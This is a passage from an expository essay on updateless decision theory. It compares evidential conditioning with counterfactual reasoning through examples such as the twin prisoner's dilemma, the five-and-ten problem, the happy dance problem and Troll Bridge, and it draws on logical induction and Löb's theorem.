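Similar programs' choices may not be very correlated. Kollin imagines two developers who start their AIs with simple principles and let the AIs improve over time. Small initial differences or later accidents could leave the AIs with quite different ways of choosing. An agent with little computing power may also fail to take a correlation into account. Working out correlations takes a lot of computation, and considering only causal effects is often a good shortcut, so a crude approximation of UEDT might behave much like CDT and defect.

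A 2009 comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* described a hard case of this kind. Omega asks two people to each design an AI, and will reward each designer according to their AI's total score. After taking some tests separately, the AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. The commenter thought that designers who would themselves defect should make their AIs defect too, but disliked adding an exception to an otherwise general decision algorithm. For an AI that conditions on its own choice, the answer depends on how much that choice reveals about what the other designer built.

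Kollin's own model contains a further limit. It assumes that the two approximations are independent once one knows what ideal UDT recommends, so an agent that knows the recommendation learns nothing more about the other agent from its own output. Take the two agents that each follow the ideal with probability 0.9. The values under conditioning depend on how confident the agent already is that the ideal recommends cooperating:

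| Probability that the ideal recommends cooperating | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| 0.9 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 2.69 | 2.93 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 3.70 |

The agent cooperates while it is unsure and defects once it is nearly certain that the ideal theory says to cooperate. This is the tickle defense again. Kollin makes it a condition that nothing screens off the correlation, and can answer that agents approximate a theory because they don't know what it recommends. But the condition is hard to meet, and agents that think longer are more likely to violate it.

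None of this favors surgery, as Kollin points out, since an agent doing surgery on its own node defects even when the correlation is strong. No neutral measure ranks one theory above the other, because each does best by its own way of evaluating acts. Kollin assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate with a similar opponent, and concludes only that anyone who wants this has a reason to prefer conditioning. Someone who thinks you control a near-twin's act no more than you control a lesion will not accept that assumption.

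### Whether Dai's theory covers correlated programs

In June 2013, Yudkowsky and Dai discussed on LessWrong whether UDT applied to things that merely resemble the agent. Yudkowsky had said that UDT, as people then formulated it, separated the agent from its environment, and that TDT was supposed to do better. He had in mind a version in which the universe is a function that takes the agent as input. cousin_it replied that in the versions people had been discussing, the universe program takes no input and already contains the agent, perhaps so mixed up with everything else that copies are hard to pick out. Dai said that none of Dai's own versions had ever looked like the one Yudkowsky described.

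Yudkowsky then quoted the 2009 post's description of the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. To him, a large computation containing separate copies of S seemed different from a graph of causal and logical nodes, some of which correlate with the agent without being exact copies. Dai answered that the sentence was only there to explain how physical consequences could count as logical ones, and pointed to the post's examples of programs that never call S but are logically related to it. In the same reply, Dai said that UDT was meant to handle looser correlations naturally, although the post hadn't mentioned them.

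Another participant had understood the theory the same way. Suppose the universe is a Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and that after a very long time evolution produces a structure in it logically equivalent to the agent's program. That would be enough for the versions of UDT that rely on proofs. The participant added that Dai's probabilistic version wouldn't need the equivalence.

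If Dai's description is right, M has to give different probabilities for a near-twin's act depending on what S returns, even when no exact relationship holds between the near-twin and S. Conditioning does this without any addition to the theory, but proof search can't, because the agent has nothing to prove about a program that only tends to agree with it. The exchange therefore counts heavily against the view that M tracks implications.

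The exchange is weaker evidence against a counterfactual M. Yudkowsky expected TDT's graph to handle correlated nodes too, and Dai claimed only that UDT should handle them as well as TDT if both had the same method for finding logical consequences. A counterfactual M would need a graph in which near-twins share the right node, and Kollin's example shows how much M would depend on that graph. On the evidential reading, UDT needs no such graph, and Kollin's argument defends Dai's original theory against the version Kollin calls standard.

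## Conditioning on an output the program does not give

Conditioning needs no graph, but the agent has to give every option a nonzero probability. If the agent has worked out that S refuses to pay Omega, it gives "S returns 'pay'" probability zero, so it has no conditional probabilities with which to evaluate paying. This is the main technical objection to the evidential reading. Dai answers that the agent conditions before it has worked out what S returns, but then its choice depends on how it treats statements that are in fact false.

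### Zero divided by zero

The conditional probability of E given S(X) = Y is defined as the ratio P(E and S(X) = Y) / P(S(X) = Y), so it should be the number r that gives P(E and S(X) = Y) when multiplied by P(S(X) = Y). If P(S(X) = Y) is zero, P(E and S(X) = Y) is also zero, because it can't be larger, and every r satisfies this condition. The agent could assign a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 to Omega forecasting payment given that S pays, and neither would conflict with its other beliefs.

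An arbitrary value for an option the agent won't take matters because the agent uses that value to decide not to take it. Jessica Taylor, in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, considers an agent that knows its own code and is certain that it will take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill. Conditioning on taking the $10 gives an arbitrary value. If that value happens to be low, the agent takes the $5, and its belief was accurate. This is the five-and-ten problem with an undefined probability in place of a spurious proof.

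Taylor also points out that a fully Bayesian EDT agent would face a circularity. It would have to construct every possible world and then condition on its act, but each of those worlds contains a copy of the agent doing the same thing, so the calculation never ends. Under surgery, the agent sets its act directly and discards whatever the copy computes, so it can ignore the copy, at least when nobody is predicting it. But Taylor still sees a problem for CDT. If a deterministic agent always takes the $10, a physical law fails in a world where it takes the $5, and that failure could have other consequences.

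Giving the option a tiny probability doesn't always help. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If the acts are worth $5 and $10 and repairing the damage costs $1,000, the agent values the better act at −$990, because it needs the repair conditional on taking the $10. It therefore takes the $5. The conditional probability is defined, but it reflects what could cause the agent to take the $10.

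Dai's version of conditioning avoids the problem of cosmic rays, because they change what a machine does and not what S returns. But Soares and Fallenstein expected similar trouble when an agent conditions on a fact about its program. If a deterministic program returned something other than what it does return, some law of logic would have to fail. They asked which law would fail and how that would affect every other program, but they were not sure that these questions have answers.

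### The cost of staying undecided

Dai's 2019 explanation of why UDT needs logical uncertainty implies a remedy, which is to use probabilities from before the agent has settled what S returns. Every output then has a positive probability, so the ratio is defined. But the agent needs good probabilities in cases where it has little reason to get them right.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take two agents facing Omega in the counterfactual mugging. Both are 99.9% sure that S refuses to pay. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.1%:

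| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| S refuses, Omega forecasts refusal | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| S pays, Omega forecasts payment | 0.0009 | 0 |
| S pays, Omega forecasts refusal | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Probability of a forecast of payment if S pays | 0.9 | 0 |

The two agents' probabilities for any statement differ by at most 0.0009. Both value refusing at 100, but the first values paying at 4,550, so it pays, while the second values paying at 50, so it refuses. The first agent was wrong to be so sure that it would refuse. The second correctly predicted its refusal, but if Omega is reliable, that agent lost thousands of dollars by misjudging the case in which it pays, which never occurred.

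The usual Dutch book arguments can't show that the second agent is mistaken. They show that someone with incoherent probabilities would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bet on Omega's forecast that applies only if S pays is void when S refuses, so the second agent never loses such a bet. Demski's betting argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* has the same limit.

### Where the probabilities could come from

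Standard probability distributions don't help, because they assign probability 1 to every theorem. If S halts on X, the record of its run is a proof of what it returns, so these distributions assign probability 0 to any other output.

Logical induction is a better candidate, because at an early stage it has not yet found the proof and can assign positive probability to several outputs of S. But making an agent updateless about mathematics as well as its observations requires specifying which stage the agent should use and how it should reason from there. Researchers looked for an answer in the years after the algorithm was invented.

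One attempt used a universal inductor, a related algorithm that assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits. One part of the agent produced logical facts, and the other chose a policy for responding to whatever facts might appear. The agent computed the expected utility of each policy over the worlds in which it followed that policy, then carried out the best one.

The attempt failed on a counterfactual mugging in which a distant digit of π replaces the coin. To pay, the agent has to give weight to the case where the digit is different. A universal inductor favors strings that a short program can generate. A short program generates the digits of π, but a string that matches π for a very long time and then departs from it needs a longer one. The inductor therefore has good beliefs about the late digits even without any axioms. Its uncertainty about which mathematical theory it was in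 did not give the agent the uncertainty it needed about what a computation returns.

Another proposal was for an agent that is only mostly updateless, to a degree set by a parameter. The designer must then choose how much mathematics the agent should know before it commits itself.

Demski and others then found that conditioning on a policy is hard to define even without uncertainty about mathematics. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, an agent might receive a pile of money, and if it does, it can do an embarrassing happy dance. The money is worth $1,000 without the dance and $900 with it. The agent expects to dance:

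| | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money, dance | 0.4 | $900 |

The agent could condition on "if I get the money, I dance", read as an implication. This rules out only the second row, so the probability of money and a dance becomes 0.4/0.9, and the policy is worth $400. Conditioning on "if I get the money, I don't dance" rules out only the third row, so the probability of money falls to 0.1/0.6, and the policy is worth about $167. The agent therefore dances, because refusing to dance seems to make the money less likely.

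Demski's remedy, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant, is to also give the agent beliefs about what its code would do on each input, whether or not it receives that input. If these facts are independent of the money, dancing is worth half of $900 and not dancing is worth half of $1,000, so the agent doesn't dance. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Omega examines the code, so the same facts are correlated with the money and the agent can take this into account. Dai's statement, "S on input 'money' returns 'dance'", is already a fact of this kind, so conditioning on it avoids the mistake. But the agent can't tell from the table alone which of the two problems it faces. Demski did not know where the agent's beliefs about the correlation should come from, and thought the new facts almost as mysterious as a list of conditional probabilities written in by hand.

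A commenter objected that an updateless agent would never do the dance, so it should not expect to. Demski agreed that this was a serious flaw in the example. But he noted that an agent with a fixed prior doesn't learn from experience, so nothing guarantees that it will be right about itself. And if the prior gave dancing a probability close to 1, the agent would dance and the prior would be correct.

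### The 2025 discussion of Bayesian limits

A fixed prior over mathematics can also make early mistakes permanent. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 post, describes UDT as an extreme case of the Bayesian demand that an agent's beliefs and plans be consistent over time. An agent that honors every commitment its earlier self would have made must honor even those based on mistakes. If one of those mistakes is mathematical, the agent could follow a foolish strategy forever.

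The post suggests an agent that uses ordinary EDT to choose policies for the future, drawing on everything it currently knows, including the theorems it has proved. It can do a lot of mathematics before committing to anything, and it would do well in versions of Newcomb's problem that it had anticipated. But if it could rewrite itself freely, it might start doing so as soon as it was created, when it knew almost nothing, and it would then have much the same problem as UDT.

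In the comments, a reader recommended a 2012 paper by the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which treats uncertainty about mathematics without requiring perfect consistency. Their later talk on the subject, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's challenge to represent uncertainty in a way that lets a person learn just by thinking or computing. One existing reply weakens the rules about which combinations of events must have probabilities. Another, from I. J. Good, imagines an assistant who withholds information from the statistician, which violates the principle that one should use all one's evidence.

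Their own proposal is to measure how incoherent a person's probabilities are. Somebody who gives a digit of π a 50% chance of being even is incoherent by the standard rules, since anyone who knows the digit can make a bet with them and be certain to win. The rate of incoherence measures how large the guaranteed loss can be relative to the stakes. A person can then compare imperfect sets of beliefs and use calculation to improve them.

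This suits a mathematical constant that one can estimate by random sampling, because standard statistics gives the probability of each sample for every possible value of the constant. A commenter on the 2025 post questioned whether it covers the more important cases, in which people use one suspected mathematical fact to constrain their beliefs about another, and found no algorithm for doing this except the one from logical induction. The difficulty with void bets also applies to UDT, because if S returns "refuse", a poor estimate of what would follow from "pay" need not produce a loss that the measure can detect.

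### Taking a limit

The problem of zero probabilities also came up in the dispute between EDT and CDT. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a blog post that the evidence on the whole strongly favors EDT. Taylor replied with the five-and-ten objection. Christiano acknowledged in a sequel, *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible* (2018), that his first post had left out this important argument for CDT. Taylor also found a new way for EDT to answer the objection, as Demski recounts in *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT (part 1)*.

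Taylor noticed that the bad belief is extremely unstable. The agent can undervalue the $10 bill only if its probability of taking it is exactly zero. If the probability is any positive number ε, the expected payoff conditional on taking the bill is

10ε / ε = 10

So Taylor starts with distributions that give every possibility some probability, lets the extra probability shrink toward zero, and allows the agent only beliefs that are limits of this process. Taylor proves that suitable beliefs always exist, using an idealized device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including probabilities that involve the device itself. Any agent with such beliefs takes the $10. The idea resembles a test in game theory that keeps an equilibrium only if it survives a tiny chance that players make mistakes.

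Taking a limit defines a conditional probability but doesn't guarantee that it is right. In the counterfactual mugging table, if the 0.1% that each agent gives to paying shrank toward zero with its division unchanged, the first agent's conditional probability of a forecast of payment would remain 0.9 and the second agent's would remain zero. With the $10 bill, every way of approaching zero gives the same answer, because the payoff depends only on the act. Taylor left open whether the method could be combined with logical uncertainty and whether a version of Troll Bridge would defeat it.

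### The troll and the bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, conditioning still seems to go wrong even though every option has a positive probability. A traveler can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the traveler crosses the bridge for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic, a troll blows it up and the payoff is −10. Demski explains the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

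If the traveler acts only on proofs, it refuses to cross, for much the same reason that the proof-searching agent settled for 5 in the earlier example whose payoff depended on the consistency of arithmetic. Demski doesn't blame it for refusing, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. An agent that uses probabilities has less excuse, since it could weigh the risk. Demski gives such an agent three rules:

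1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(wade) = 0, wade.
3. Otherwise, choose the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and wade if they are equal.

The first two rules form a probabilistic chicken rule, so the agent never has to condition on an act with probability zero. The agent is certain of everything its logic proves. If the agent crosses because of the first rule, the troll blows up the bridge.

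As in the five-and-ten problem, the trouble comes from Löb's theorem: a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ. Let φ be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent's logic can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose φ is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since φ is provable, the agent is certain of it. Conditional on crossing, it therefore expects −10, if that expectation is defined at all. Wading is worth 0, so the agent did not cross because of its third rule.
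3. The second rule never makes it cross, so it crossed because of the first.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if φ is provable, φ is true. By Löb's theorem, φ is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing leads to −10, and it wades. It still gives crossing some positive probability, but all of that probability belongs to cases where the first rule applies. The probability of "the agent crosses and the bridge blows up" therefore equals the probability of "the agent crosses", and their ratio is 1. This holds whether the agent gives crossing a probability of one in ten or one in a billion. The agent would still give up the 10 even if an explosion lowered utility by only a millionth of a unit.

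A counterfactual agent may cross. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent's logic is inconsistent, and the agent gives this a probability of 0.001. If it holds that probability fixed while it supposes that it crosses, then crossing is worth

0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98

The agent crosses, and if its logic is consistent it gets 10. It doesn't need the chicken rule, because it can evaluate an act that has probability zero. The Löbian argument also fails for it at the second step, since it might cross for the 9.98 even if it expected −10 conditional on crossing. This result, like the one for the road with the hidden digit of π, depends on a graph in which the agent's output has no effect on the mathematical fact. Some counterfactual rules don't meet this condition, including one that compares the lengths of proofs. Troll Bridge began as a counterexample to that rule.

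### Attempts to get across

Being updateless about observations doesn't help an agent that conditions. The traveler has only one input, so choosing an output is the same as choosing an input-output map.

Crossing the bridge at random doesn't help either. Demski regards random exploration as a relative of the chicken rule. One can go from "do an act if you have proved you won't" to "do it if its probability is zero", to "do it if its probability is below some small ε", to "do it at random with probability ε". Randomness is also a dumb reason to cross, so the troll still blows up the bridge. If the agent has proved that crossing is bad, it crosses only at random or because its logic has failed. Both lead to a bad result, so the Löbian argument works as before.

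A commenter objected that an agent with logical uncertainty doesn't need to prove that crossing is safe, and could cross using a rule of thumb that is right 99% of the time. Demski replied that once such an agent finds the Löbian proof, it becomes certain of the conclusion and its rule of thumb no longer matters. He says that an agent using logical induction might cross successfully many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. *Troll Bridge* omits the derivation for this case. Another commenter doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader who strongly favored crossing began with 90% of the money in the inductor's market.

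An agent that kept using probabilities from before it found the proof could avoid Demski's argument, which requires the agent to respect the proof. But the 2025 post warned about this kind of agent, which keeps its early mathematical opinions whatever it later proves. Dai has said that UDT1 updates on logical facts, so UDT1 can't avoid the argument this way.

Proofs of this kind have also caused problems in research on whether an agent can trust its future versions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle to studying agents that had to prove their acts met some standard. The obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and the paper sketches positive results for several versions of UDT. In Troll Bridge, by contrast, moving from proofs to probabilities makes the agent's refusal harder to excuse.

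### Whether refusing is a mistake

In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says that EDT fails on Troll Bridge and that variants of FDT will often succeed. He has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". The possible inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would both make the agent cross and cause the explosion. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of the inconsistency.

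Demski objects most to the circular reasoning. The agent thinks crossing is dumb because it would lead to an explosion, and thinks it would lead to an explosion because crossing is dumb. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only bad players endanger their queens, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. After an exchange with a commenter, Demski granted that it can be sensible to expect further mistakes after a move that looks foolish, but maintained that it makes no sense if those expected mistakes are the only reason the move looks foolish.

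Several commenters defended the agent. One said that its reasoning seems sane in plain words: if I cross, I must have proved that my logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so I had better not cross. Demski agreed that this is not obviously wrong for an agent that acts only on proofs, but thought it clearly wrong for one that can take a calculated risk. Another commenter held that the agent's conclusion is right for an observer who knows the code. If that observer sees the agent step onto the bridge, they should expect an explosion. The commenter objected to the agent using the observer's conclusion to decide what to do. The difference between these two uses is Yudkowsky's distinction between a piece of news and a supposition.

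Another objection is that the troll may be unfair. Suppose it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though crossing provably leads to −10. A commenter showed that the Löbian argument then applies to every agent that crosses, whatever its rule of supposition. If crossing provably leads to −10 and an agent crosses anyway, the troll punishes it. So "crossing leads to −10" is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable. Demski answered that this definition of a dumb reason assumes that an agent should evaluate its acts by what it can prove. He thought the troll should punish only what supporters of the theory under test would call dumb. But he admits that some supporters of proof-based theories see nothing dumb in an agent treating the consistency of its logic as dependent on its choice.

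Troll Bridge gives a reason to want a counterfactual M without supplying one. Kollin, whose near-twin example favors conditioning, agrees that the two versions of UDT behave differently on Troll Bridge and that people generally think the counterfactual version gets it right. But in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin finds it unclear what lesson to draw. Demski is also unsure of the remedy. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, and he allows that the problem may be too hard for any theory.

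### Agents that are not Bayesian

Garrabrant says in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that updateless versions of EDT and CDT differ only in agents with "weird non-Bayesian epistemics", which all real agents have. This explains why people build such odd examples, since a Bayesian agent can use the tickle defense.

Troll Bridge shows what the defense requires. If the traveler knew its own probabilities, it would know that P(cross) is above zero and that its first rule therefore doesn't apply, and it could conclude that the bridge is safe. But if its logic were inconsistent, it could refute every statement and would give crossing a probability of zero. Proving that P(cross) is positive would therefore prove its logic consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency. So the traveler lacks this self-knowledge and can't gain it by thinking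 longer.

Real agents have more ordinary limitations too. They can't finish every calculation, and they can be wrong about how their own programs behave, like the agent that overrated its carefulness in crossing roads. Dai's theory requires some such limitation, because an agent that met the full Bayesian standard could condition only on the output that S actually returns. The evidential reading of UDT therefore requires an agent that is non-Bayesian about its own program, and Garrabrant's reason for expecting conditioning and counterfactuals to agree does not apply to such an agent.
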